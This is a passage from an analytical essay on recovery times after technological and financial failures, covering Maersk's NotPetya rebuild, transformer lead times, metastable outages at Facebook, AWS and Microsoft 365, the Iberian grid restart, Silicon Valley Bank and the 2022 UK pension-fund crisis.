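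Estimates of repair time based on ordinary projects can be far too long. A company that replaces 45,000 computers in normal times has to work around the people using them, test every application and stay within a budget. Maersk had no working systems to protect, so it could skip much of this. A determined organisation will probably finish repairs faster than an R calculated from normal working practice suggests, which gives some support to the view that societies respond well to technological failures.

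But Maersk was also lucky. A domain controller is a server that stores an organisation's user accounts and controls who can log in to what. Large companies run many of them with copies of the same records, so losing one does little harm, but the copies don't protect against a program that attacks every connected server. Business Knowledge's newsletter article *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown* says that the company rebuilt from one uninfected domain controller in Ghana, which survived because it was offline during a power cut. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *NotPetya* (2019) asked whether the power cut was pure luck, and urged companies to take a copy of their data offline every day rather than depend on luck.

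An unreliable electricity supply had kept NotPetya from reaching the server that Maersk most needed for the repair. Without that server, Maersk's technicians could still have reinstalled Windows on 45,000 PCs, but they would then have had to reconstruct the accounts and permissions that let people use them. The unreliable supply was a form of friction that limited the spread and also shortened the response, a possibility that the simple model with separate factors for T and R leaves out.

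Snabe said that Maersk's volume fell by 20 per cent while the company worked with almost no IT, and staff kept cargo moving by hand. The attack still cost the company between 250 and 300 million dollars. The speed of the rebuild also depended on the availability of outside specialists. The same 130 people could not help every company if an attack hit many large ones in the same week.

The main figures for the four attacks are these:

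| Attack | Time to do the damage | Devices | Time to repair | Main limit on repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | Within a day | 45,000 to 60,000 PCs and 4,000 servers | 10 days to 5 weeks | Skilled staff and a surviving copy of the accounts |
| KA-SAT, 2022 | About 45 minutes for most modems | Tens of thousands of modems | More than 34 days | Delivery of new modems through distributors |
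| US home routers, 2023 | Up to 72 hours | Hundreds of thousands of routers | Unknown; several days for some customers | Stock and delivery of new routers |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Part of one day | Control equipment at 30 or more sites | Unpublished | Work at unmanned sites and replacement of ruined devices |

The times in the second column are more reliable than those in the fourth. A network operator or an outside researcher can see when devices drop off the network, but no one has to publish the date when the last customer got service back.

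### Waiting for a large transformer

Maersk could buy 45,000 PCs because factories make them by the million and any one will do. Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on its way from a power station to the grid, are built to order. CWIEME Berlin, a trade fair for electrical manufacturers, says factories engineer each one for a particular project and test it individually. Extra technicians at the damaged site can't make the factory finish sooner.

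A transformer's lead time is the wait between order and delivery. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts it at around 50 weeks in 2021 and an average of 120 in 2024. In the consultancy's survey for the second quarter of 2025, which Power Magazine reports, lead times averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks, or about two years and nine months, for generator step-up units, which raise the voltage at a power station. Demand for step-up units had nearly quadrupled since 2019, partly because of new power plants and data centres.

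More recent figures are no better for the largest units. pv magazine (2026) cites PwC analysts who give waits of up to four years. Power Peak Digest, citing the consultancy Rystad Energy, reports waits of more than 24 months for units of 100 megavolt-amperes and above in Europe and North America, and three to six years in some cases. It also reports that waits have largely stopped growing over the past year, and that new factory capacity planned for 2026 to 2028 could shorten them.

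A utility with a suitable spare in its yard still has to move and install a very heavy machine, but R doesn't include two or three years of manufacturing. The number of spares it needs depends on the lead time. Suppose a utility has 100 identical transformers and one fails each year on average. With a lead time of 50 weeks, it should expect about one more failure before the replacement for the first arrives. With 128 weeks, it should expect about two and a half. A stock that was large enough in 2021 may be too small now, even though the transformers fail no more often.

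Standard designs make each spare more useful. If 20 substations have 20 different transformers, the utility needs 20 spares to be ready for a failure at any one of them, but it needs only one if all 20 have the same design. A manufacturer can also start building a standard unit before anyone has ordered it.

The market for smaller transformers offers some evidence for both ideas. Distribution transformers, which serve local streets, are more uniform and sell in much greater numbers. Their lead times peaked above 100 weeks in 2023 and have since eased, according to CWIEME Berlin. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* attributes the improvement in pole-mounted units to utilities that stockpiled them in 2022 and 2023 and then ordered less, which let factories catch up. Meanwhile, lead times for pad-mounted units, which stand on the ground, rose to about 75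 weeks. But the stockpiling probably made the queue longer while it was going on, so utilities do better to build a reserve before a shortage begins.

Standardisation can also help an attacker. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* warns that standard configurations across many sites can make an attack repeatable, and the default passwords in the Polish substations are an example. But a utility can buy transformers with the same voltages and dimensions without giving its controllers the same password.

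None of the four attacks destroyed a large transformer. Lead times describe ordinary orders, so they don't predict how long a blackout would last. After a disaster, a utility might borrow a transformer, move one from a less important site or persuade another customer to give up its place in the queue, and the grid can often carry power around a missing transformer. These remedies work best when only a few transformers have failed. A utility with three spares is well prepared for occasional breakdowns, but if an attack ruins ten transformers in one night, it has to find seven replacements elsewhere.

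## Systems that stay down after the cause is removed

A utility can take most of a day to restore power after a blackout, even if all its transformers are intact. A computer service can also stay down for hours after engineers find and correct the bad command or missing record, even when no hardware needs replacing. In these cases, correcting the original fault is only an early part of the response time R.

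Much of the extra downtime comes from three mechanisms. The people making the repair may need tools, doors or phones that rely on the failed system. Work that piled up during the outage may overload the system as soon as it returns. The parts may also have to restart in a certain order, with each one checked before the next starts.

### Facebook's engineers lose their tools

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*. A private fibre network, the backbone, connects Facebook's data centres. Facebook (2021) reported the next day that the outage began during routine maintenance, when a command meant to measure the backbone's spare capacity disconnected every data centre. A checking program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

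The loss of the backbone then caused a second failure. DNS translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. Facebook's DNS servers advertise their location to the rest of the internet, and the company had set them to withdraw the advertisement whenever they could not reach a data centre. This is useful when one site has a bad connection, because it sends users to a better one. On 4 October every site lost its connection, so all of them withdrew their advertisements. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody could find them. *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) cites Cloudflare, an outside network company, which saw a burst of route changes at about 15:40 UTC. By 15:58 the routes to Facebook's key DNS servers had gone.

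Engineers would normally have corrected the backbone remotely. They could not connect to the data centres because the networks were down, and many of their tools for diagnosing outages needed DNS, which depended on the backbone they were trying to repair. Companies guard against this with out-of-band access, a way to reach and repair a system without relying on the system itself. Facebook had an out-of-band network, but it was also down.

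Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centres. It had designed the buildings to be hard to enter and the routers to be hard to modify even with physical access, so the engineers needed extra time to get in and start work. Facebook gives no times for the separate steps, but this step was probably the longest, since the rest of the network came back once the backbone did.

Organisations that kept their BitLocker keys on servers that crashed in July 2024 also needed the broken system in order to repair it. A circular dependence like this is easy to overlook because it causes no trouble while the tools and the system both work.

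### How retries keep a server overloaded

Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and its customers send 750. It crashes, and when engineers restart it a minute later, 45,000 requests are waiting. The server has 250 requests a second to spare, so it clears the queue in three minutes.

Suppose that each customer's program waits ten seconds for an answer, then gives up and sends the request once more. A request that arrives just after the restart has at least 45,000 others ahead of it, so it would have to wait at least 45 seconds. Every program gives up before then, so every request arrives twice. The server receives 1,500 requests a second but can answer only 1,000, so the queue grows by 500 a second. The server works at full speed, but mostly on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. The overload continues even though the crash is over and the customers want no more than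 they did before it.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. In a passage that Brooker (2021) quotes, Bronson and colleagues regard the loop as the root cause, because many triggers can start it. In the example, fixing the bug behind the crash would prevent that crash, but a power cut or a burst of visitors could still start the same overload.

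Because each request arrives twice, the load falls below 1,000 only if customers' own demand falls below 500. Charapko (2024) uses the same three figures in a hypothetical example: a capacity of 1,000, a normal load of 750 and recovery only below about 500. A server that handles 750 on a normal day can't recover at that load. Engineers have to empty the queue or temporarily turn customers away, which they call shedding load. If they admit only 300 customer requests a second, the server receives 600 and the queue shrinks by 400 a second. Once the wait drops below ten seconds, the retries stop and engineers can readmit everyone.

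The epidemic model also had such a limit, beyond which the outbreak outgrew the capacity to treat it. Here, the extra cases are repeat requests from the same customers.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports for this pattern. They describe 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, and class at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade as metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Engineers shed load directly to recover in over 55 per cent of cases. Many reports gave few details, so Huang and colleagues sometimes had to judge whether a feedback loop was present. Companies also tend to publish reports on their worst outages, so these durations are probably longer than those of a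 typical metastable failure.

Companies accept the risk because the arrangements that cause it are useful. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handling 90 per cent of requests, the whole system can serve 3,000. If the cache then fails, all 3,000 requests go to a database built for 300. Retries are useful too. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls them an excellent way to deal with brief failures, since a request lost to a momentary fault usually succeeds the second time. Without them, a company would have fewer long outages but many more small errors.

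### Amazon's twelve extra hours

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage, and much of the internet runs on it. Its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 is a good test case because AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives a time for almost every stage.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely, became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS runs several copies of the program that keeps the database's DNS records up to date. One copy was unusually slow and wrote an old set of records over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old set while removing outdated records, which left the database with no address. The software could not correct this, so engineers had to fix it by hand. They traced the fault to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25.

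In this first stage, the repair depended partly on the system that had failed, because several internal tools also needed DynamoDB. The repair sped up after a temporary fix at 1:15 restored key tools. Customers could not open support cases until 2:40.

The problems lasted longer in EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. Those already running carried on normally, but customers could not start new ones. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes. Renewal requires DynamoDB, so the leases ran out during the outage, and EC2 does not start new virtual computers on a server without a lease. At 2:25 the program began to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the program put each one back in the queue. This retry storm came from Amazon's own machines, not from customers,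 and AWS calls the result "congestive collapse".

AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies for nearly two hours without success. At 4:14 they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues, and all the leases were back by 5:28. One case can't prove much, and the earlier attempts may have helped a little, but the timing suggests that shedding load fixed the problem.

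New virtual computers could then start, but many had no network connection because updates to their network settings had also piled up. Clearing that backlog took just over five hours, until 10:36, and was the longest single step.

Meanwhile an automatic protection was making things worse. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, run regular health checks and stop sending traffic to any machine that fails one. Some new machines failed only because their network settings had not arrived, so the load balancers kept removing healthy machines and putting them back. This overloaded the checking system, which then took whole groups of machines out of service. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36, and the connection errors stopped.

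EC2 was fully back at 1:50 p.m., 11 hours and 25 minutes after engineers cleared the first fault, which had taken them 2 hours and 37 minutes. Some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, waited longer. When the login credentials of their machines expired, Redshift's software began to replace the machines but could not start new ones, which left the customers' databases stuck halfway through the change. AWS restored the last of these databases at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 26 hours after engineers repaired the DNS records.

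### Microsoft 365 and the redirected traffic

Load balancing can also spread a failure. *Lecture 7 Dealing with Metastability*, from a university course, describes how a balancer moves work from a failed machine to healthy ones until they also fail. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and share a load of 850. If one fails, the other nine receive about 94 each and keep running. If a second fails, the remaining eight receive about 106 each and soon fail too.

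The servers are then hard to bring back one at a time. The first to restart would receive all 850 requests and fail again. Until nine servers are running, engineers have to keep customers out or let in only a fraction of them.

Microsoft 365, the company's office software service, had a similar failure on 12 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that it affected 74 countries. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online, its email service. These servers had a Windows defect that made them stop responding under heavy load. A Microsoft executive quoted in Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) attributes this to lock contention, which happens when many tasks wait for exclusive use of the same resource.

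The defect came with an update in July and did no harm until three conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) puts the loss of capacity at 14 per cent. If the traffic was evenly shared, that alone gave each remaining server about 16 per cent more work. Microsoft says the servers could have coped with all three conditions without the defect. When some stopped responding, the service automatically sent their traffic to others, and the failure spread. More than 80 per cent of the gateway servers eventually stopped responding, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026).

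The impact lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which summarises the final report. Some customers recovered sooner. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, reports that his email began to arrive again after nearly 18 hours. Microsoft then spent another 12 hours monitoring the service and clearing delayed email before declaring the incident resolved.

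The American peak must have passed during the night, many hours before the impact ended, so the demand that set off the failure can't explain how long it lasted. But Amazon's outage is a clearer case of metastable failure, because its DNS fault was gone by 2:25 a.m., whereas the Windows defect could stop a restarted server again for as long as it remained.

### Restarting a power grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, for their pumps, fans and controls. They normally take it from the grid, which can't supply it after a total blackout. A few stations, often hydroelectric ones, can start without outside power, which is called black-start capability. Operators use these stations, together with any live lines from neighbouring countries, to restore the rest of the grid.

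The grid in Spain and Portugal went down on 28 April 2025 because its voltage rose too high, not because of the usual shortage of power. As Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains, many power stations help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. When the voltage rose too far, protective devices disconnected some stations. Those stations then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more stations disconnected.

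The first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and the whole system had collapsed by 12:33:24. Operators could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, but they switched these by hand and had no time to connect the ones that were still off. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, says that about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32.

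The first step of the restoration was quick. A line from France was carrying power into Spain at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and one from Morocco at 13:04 (ENTSO-E, 2025). Operators then worked inwards from these lines and outwards from the black-start stations.

Each black-start station first supplies a small separate grid, known as an island. Operators switch on a line, connect some customers and adjust the station's output to match. If they connect too many customers at once, the frequency drops and the island can collapse. Operators can join two islands only when their frequencies and voltages match closely, so they have to stabilise each island first.

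Spain had eight islands running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest, but attempts failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, which had to wait for power from neighbouring regions. Portugal's two black-start stations also failed at first. One started at 16:11 and the other at 17:26, nearly five hours after the blackout began. Power reached Portugal through a line from Spain at 18:36, but operators did not restore the whole Portuguese transmission grid until 00:22, almost six hours later. Spain finished at about 04:00. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by 07:00 (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

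Circular dependence also slowed this work. Transmission operators, local distribution companies and power stations must talk constantly to restore a grid. The transmission operators' voice systems kept working, but those of some distribution companies and power stations failed. Small solar installations also made restoration harder, because operators could not monitor or control many of them, and their output could upset the balance of an island.

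The times for the four outages are as follows:

| Outage | Collapse | Restoration | Longest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | About 18 minutes, as seen from outside | Almost 6 hours | Probably getting engineers into the data centres and working on the equipment |
| Iberian grid, 2025 | 27 seconds from the first large loss of generation | Nearly 12 hours in Portugal and 15½ in Spain | Extending the supply from the first live lines to the rest of the grid |
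| AWS, 2025 | At once for DynamoDB; EC2's leases ran out over the next 2½ hours | 14 hours for EC2 | Clearing the backlog of network settings, 5 hours |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Impact began at 16:20 UTC | 23 hours 50 minutes, then 12 hours of monitoring and clearing email | Restoring access to mailboxes |

### What shortens a recovery

Out-of-band access helps only if it is separate from the main network. Facebook's emergency network was down when the company needed it. The investigators of the Iberian blackout recommend that grid operators and key power stations have at least 24 hours of voice and data links that do not use public networks. Twenty-four hours would have covered the whole restoration in both countries, with some hours to spare.

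Attackers can also use any extra way into a system, as Viasat found when intruders reached its satellite network through a remote-access device. Facebook considered this tradeoff after its outage and kept its strict security, judging that better daily protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is reasonable, though the strict security would have mattered much less if the emergency network had worked. A company in Facebook's position would probably gain more from separating that network properly than from weakening its security.

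Amazon's engineers got its leases moving again by shedding load. Shedding hurts the customers who are turned away, so it matters whom the engineers choose. During the same outage, AWS delayed tasks that could wait so that programs needing an immediate answer could get one. It has since said it will limit incoming work according to the length of the queue, which should start the shedding before anyone has diagnosed the problem. But shedding has to suit the failure. The Iberian grid automatically disconnected customers, a response its operators had planned for a power shortage, and this did nothing to stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

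Rehearsal saves engineers time working out what to do. Facebook regularly takes a service, a data centre or an entire region offline in exercises it calls storms, and it credits them with the smooth return of its services in 2021. This is the company's own judgement, and it had never rehearsed losing the whole backbone. AWS plans to add tests of the recovery it had no procedure for. The Iberian investigators want realistic black-start tests at least every three years, and joint exercises for all the companies that must cooperate in a restoration.

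A rehearsal can miss a problem if its equipment differs from the live service's. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that Microsoft's newer servers were more vulnerable to the defect than those in its test labs. Crashing a live service to see whether it recovers is also risky. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using mathematical models and simulations to predict when a service is in danger, which would at least help engineers decide where a rehearsal is most worth the risk.

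### When a slower restart finishes sooner

Some of the delay in these recoveries was deliberate. Once Facebook's backbone was working, the company chose not to switch on all its services at once because the rush of returning users might have crashed them again. Individual data centres were also drawing tens of megawatts less power than usual, and a sudden return to normal could have endangered their electrical systems. Facebook raised the load gradually and had no further systemwide failure.

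Suppose a careful restart takes eight hours and always works. A fast one takes five, but has a probability p of collapsing at the end, after which the engineers have to start again. If they keep trying the fast method, it takes 5/(1 − p) hours on average. At a 20 per cent risk of collapse the average is 6¼ hours, less than the careful restart takes, but at 50 per cent it is 10 hours. The two methods take the same time on average when the risk is 37.5 per cent. The break-even risk is lower if a second collapse also damages equipment.

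The average is the wrong basis for choosing a restart when a reserve is running out. If a hospital's generator has six hours of fuel left, the careful restart will certainly come too late, while the fast one will come in time with probability 1 − p. Engineers might then be right to accept a risk that would be foolish if they had a full day.

It is hard to tell afterwards how much of the caution was necessary. At Amazon, new virtual computers were starting normally by 10:36 a.m., but engineers kept some limits on customers' requests until 1:50 p.m. Keeping the limits for those three hours may have prevented another collapse, but one hour might have been enough, and nobody tried lifting them sooner.

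The time Facebook's engineers spent getting through doors, and the time Portuguese operators spent on stations that would not start, did not make either restart safer. Checks between steps can make a restart safer, and the Iberian investigators recommend more of them for small solar installations. They want clear rules for reconnecting these installations because energising a line with many solar panels too early can bring down a fragile island of restored grid.

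## Repairs that must wait for permission or agreement

Many repairs involve other people's property, money or legal rights, so somebody has to agree before the work starts. Water from a burst pipe can run straight through a neighbour's ceiling, but a plumber needs the owner's consent to open that ceiling up. Facebook's engineers didn't face this delay, because they could restart their own network without asking anyone outside the company.

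A repair of this kind can be delayed while people recognise the problem, find out who has the authority to act, check that the remedy is safe and lawful, and coordinate everyone who must carry it out. In the block of flats, a tenant may mistake the leak for old damp. The managing agent may not know whether the landlord or the insurer can approve the job, the insurer may want a second quotation, and the plumber may need access to three flats on the same day.

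Involving more parties also makes repair harder and harm easier. Suppose a repair needs the agreement of 20 organisations, and each has a 90 per cent chance of answering within a day. If they act independently, the chance that all 20 answer within a day is only about 12 per cent. Now suppose 20 organisations each have a 90 per cent chance of blocking an attack. The attacker needs only one of them to fail, and the chance that at least one does is about 88 per cent.

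Institutional friction can also slow harm if the harm requires someone's approval. A loan committee delays a fraudulent borrower as well as an honest one. But in the American bank run of 2023 and the British pension-fund crisis of 2022, the damage spread through ordinary transactions that needed no special approval.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term, government-backed mortgage bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94 per cent of its deposits had no federal insurance, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital.

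Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, and California's regulator closed it that morning. Sablik (2024) puts the two amounts at a quarter and 62 per cent of the bank's deposits.

A bank that needs cash quickly can borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window by pledging collateral, such as bonds, which the Fed can sell if the bank doesn't repay. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports that SVB had pledged little collateral there and had never made a test transaction. SVB kept securities at a custody bank and had pledged others to the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, a lender owned by its member banks, but it could not move either group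 to the Fed quickly.

The Federal Reserve's review does not examine events after 8 March, according to its *Preface* (2023). *Federal Home Loan Banks* (2024), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, covers the next two days in more detail. On the afternoon of 9 March, SVB asked the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco for $20 billion on top of the $30 billion it already owed. Home Loan Banks usually fill a request from an established member within minutes, but they raise the money by selling debt during market hours, so they set a deadline for same-day loans. The San Francisco bank could not fill SVB's request, and cited market conditions, the size and lateness of the request, and the need to understand what was happening at SVB.

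The Home Loan Bank also tried to release SVB's spare collateral so that SVB could pledge it to the Fed. This normally required all three to agree on which lender had first claim on which assets. SVB failed before the two lenders could work on the transfer.

Signature Bank in New York had similar trouble the next day. It missed the cut-off for sending securities from its custodian to the Fed, so its Home Loan Bank gave the Fed first claim on about $7.1 billion of collateral instead. The Fed's transfer system was closed for the weekend, and moving more collateral required a second agreement. Regulators closed Signature on Sunday, before the parties had finished that agreement. On Monday the Home Loan Bank gave the Fed first claim on another $18.4 billion of collateral, for the benefit of the temporary bank that had replaced Signature.

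Opinions differ on whether faster paperwork would have saved SVB. *Lender of Last Resort* (2025) says the bank was solvent and had ample collateral, but couldn't borrow enough because of operational limits and regulatory decisions. The columnist Matt Levine, quoted in Future of Capitalism (2023), thought it had enough collateral to pay Thursday's withdrawals but missed a 4 p.m. cut-off. He wasn't sure it would have survived the weekend. The Federal Reserve concludes that SVB had too little cash and collateral for withdrawals on this scale.

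The figures support the Fed's view. The Home Loan Bank released about $50.3 billion of collateral after SVB repaid its $30 billion loan, so the collateral exceeded the loan by roughly $20 billion. That is a fifth of the withdrawals SVB expected on 10 March. The securities at the custody bank would have helped, but probably not for long.

First Republic, another Californian bank, shows what faster access could achieve. It signed its three-party agreement over the weekend of 11 and 12 March, and Bank Director's *Who's Afraid of the Discount Window?* (2024) reports that it borrowed $109 billion from the Fed. The loans did not repair its business, and it still failed on 1 May, but they gave the authorities seven weeks. The authorities used part of that time to run an auction, and JPMorgan Chase bought the bank on the day it closed. Regulators did not need the emergency guarantee they had used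 for SVB and Signature.

The longest delay at SVB came before the run. In November 2021 supervisors told the bank that it had not properly tested its emergency sources of cash, and 16 months later it had only partly fixed this. Its own stress test in August 2022 showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. Managers called the shortfall "operational" and planned to expand the bank's borrowing options by the end of the year, but had not finished by March 2023. In October 2022 they changed the test's assumptions, which reduced the cash it required by about $13 billion but did not give the bank any more cash.

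The supervisors were also slow. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describes their approach as "too deliberative" and says they kept gathering evidence in search of consensus. They planned to downgrade the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they finished.

### Pension funds that could not pay in time

Many British employers' pension schemes promise a set income for life. To match these long commitments, they buy long-term government bonds (gilts), often through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. These funds borrow to buy more gilts.

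Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *Fire sales of safe assets*, give an example. A scheme with £100 puts £30 into a fund, which borrows £120 and buys gilts worth £150. If gilts fall by 20 per cent, the fund's holdings are worth £120, the same as its debt. The scheme still has £70, but the fund's lenders have no claim on that money. Unless the scheme transfers some of it in time, the fund has to sell gilts.

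On 23 September 2022 the British government announced a budget plan that alarmed investors, and the prices of gilts, which are British government bonds, fell sharply. When a bond's price falls, its yield, the return a buyer gets at the current price, rises. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the events day by day in a letter to Parliament.

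| Day | Change in long-term gilt yields (basis points) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 23 September | +30 | Fund managers give the Bank their first warnings |
| Monday 26 September | +50 | Managers warn of forced sales of at least £50 billion, in a market that trades about £12 billion a day |
| Tuesday 27 September | −20 in the morning, then +67 by evening | The Bank briefs its Financial Policy Committee; staff design a remedy overnight |
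| Wednesday 28 September | More than −100 after the announcement | The Bank announces late in the morning that it will buy gilts |

The largest one-day rise in records going back to 2000 had been 29 basis points. People recognised this problem much faster than the one at SVB. In Cyprus Mail's *Under water* (2022), one fund manager told Reuters that the firm foresaw serious trouble by Monday evening and a systemic problem by Wednesday morning.

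Pooled funds, which make up 10 to 15 per cent of the LDI market, each invest for many small pension schemes, typically more than 20. Breeden (2022), in *Risks from leverage*, says that these clients usually had a week to provide more money, and sometimes two. On Tuesday evening, managers told the Bank that several funds would probably have to start winding up the next morning, so the deadline T was about five days from the budget announcement. Even if a fund had asked its clients for money on the Friday, a response time R of one to two weeks would have made W between −2 and −9 days.

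The schemes had plenty of money. Pinter and colleagues estimate that schemes and LDI funds together held about £1.58 trillion of financial assets at the end of August, and that their net borrowing was only 5 per cent of that. Higher yields also improved the schemes' long-term finances by reducing the present value of the pensions they owed. But trustees had to formally approve transfers, and a pooled fund had to collect from many schemes, each of which had a reason to wait and see whether the others would pay. Breeden adds that clients could lose only what they had invested in a fund, so some might have chosen not to pay at all.

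British life insurers held similar assets but kept the related debts on their own books, so they did not need another institution's trustees to release the money. Pinter and colleagues report that insurers paid nearly £70 billion in collateral calls on derivatives that quarter and sold almost no gilts. In the week after the budget, pooled funds sold about 12 percentage points more of their gilts than similar funds with a single client. This comparison is weaker because the two groups already differed slightly before the crisis, but it fits the explanation that coordination was slow.

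It was also unclear who could act. The Bank of England did not regulate the schemes, their managers or the funds. Two other British regulators supervised the schemes and managers, and most of the funds were based abroad. The Bank could not order anyone to send the money, but it could buy gilts.

### How the authorities suspended the usual rules

Both crises also support the view that institutional friction matters less than it seems, because governments can suspend it. American regulators closed SVB on a Friday. By Sunday evening the Treasury, the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had promised to protect every depositor at SVB and Signature, including those with deposits above the insurance limit. MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) explains that the Fed also opened a programme that lent to banks for up to a year. The programme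 valued banks' bonds at face value instead of the lower market price, so banks could borrow against them without first taking the loss. In Britain, the Bank of England began buying gilts five days after the budget announcement and within a day of hearing that funds were about to wind up.

The Bank's purchases held gilt prices up while the slow transfers went ahead, but they did not make trustees decide any faster. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 working days, and in that time LDI funds raised more than £40 billion and sold more than £30 billion of gilts. The emergency measure therefore lengthened T enough for the ordinary procedure to finish.

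Existing law made this speed possible. The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, but Congress had already written an exception for risks to the whole financial system. The Bank of England had a legal duty to protect financial stability and had been discussing temporary bond purchases of this kind since 2020. Schneider (2023) notes in *SVB collapse puts Fed's faith in a strong, low-risk financial system* that the Fed's measures came from a playbook it had developed in 2008 and expanded during the pandemic.

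Only a few people in each country had to agree. In Britain, the Bank's executives decided after the Financial Policy Committee recommended action and the Treasury promised to cover any losses. The American guarantee needed recommendations from the FDIC and the Fed's board, then a decision by the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the president. All of them could confer within a weekend. The weekend also helped because banks make few large payments until Monday, so it worked rather like a trading pause.

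The remedy was also digital. A central bank can create money and transfer it electronically, without waiting for parts or a repair queue. Often the promise of money is enough. The Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of gilts a day but bought only £3.7 billion in total in its first six auctions. It could also reverse the purchases if they were a mistake, and it had sold all the gilts by 12 January 2023.

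Few of the repairs after cyber attacks and blackouts have these advantages. A government can waive the planning permit for a transformer, but a factory still has to build it. Even with instant approval for the repairs in Poland, technicians would still have had to travel to each substation. With a new technology such as AI, nobody may yet have the legal power to act, and a legislature would have to create that power first. Waiving the tests on a software patch removes the delay but not the risk that the patch is faulty.

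Even in finance, the emergency measures came too late for SVB. They contained the run by reassuring depositors at other banks, which was probably more important than saving one bank, but they are not evidence that authorities can always act before the first institution fails.

### What the delays protect

The agreement SVB had no time to sign prevents a bank from pledging the same bonds to two lenders who each believe they have first claim. Requiring trustees' approval protects members' savings from a fund manager who might use them to rescue a failing fund. The San Francisco lender had good reason to ask questions before lending $20 billion to a bank that was losing more than $40 billion in a day. Supervisors have to justify their findings because a wrong one can harm a sound bank.

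The value of a check depends on what the delay costs. Suppose a check takes a day and has a 2 per cent chance of catching a mistake that would cost £500 million. The check saves £10 million on average, so it is worth making when a day's delay costs £1 million but not when it costs £50 million. A check that is worth making in an ordinary week can therefore be a mistake in a crisis. But this gives people who want to avoid a check a reason to declare a crisis.

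Emergency powers need limits. *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) argues that they should be used only in exceptional cases, because firms that expect a rescue take less care and the public may bear the losses. The Bank therefore announced an end date at the start, bought only the types of gilt under stress, and paid only relatively distressed prices. These limits took effect after the purchases began, so they caused little delay. Pinter and colleagues argue that the end date also gave the schemes a reason to settle their differences and pay. In the United States, the FDIC had to recover the cost of the guarantee from other banks through a special charge.

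Preparation can shorten the response without removing the checks. Cyprus Mail's *Many small US banks not ready to borrow from Fed* (2023) reports that arranging access to the discount window can take weeks, which a bank can spare before a run but not during one. In July 2023, American regulators encouraged banks to make small test transactions.

British regulators linked the size of a fund's reserves to its response time. The Bank of England's *LDI minimum resilience* (2023) recommends that funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 250 basis points, and that schemes be able to deliver collateral within five days. A fund whose clients need longer has to withstand a larger rise. Trustees can therefore keep a slow approval process if their fund holds enough reserves to last until the collateral arrives. According to The Pensions Regulator's *Market oversight*, LDI funds remained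 resilient when yields rose in January 2025, though that was a milder test than 2022.

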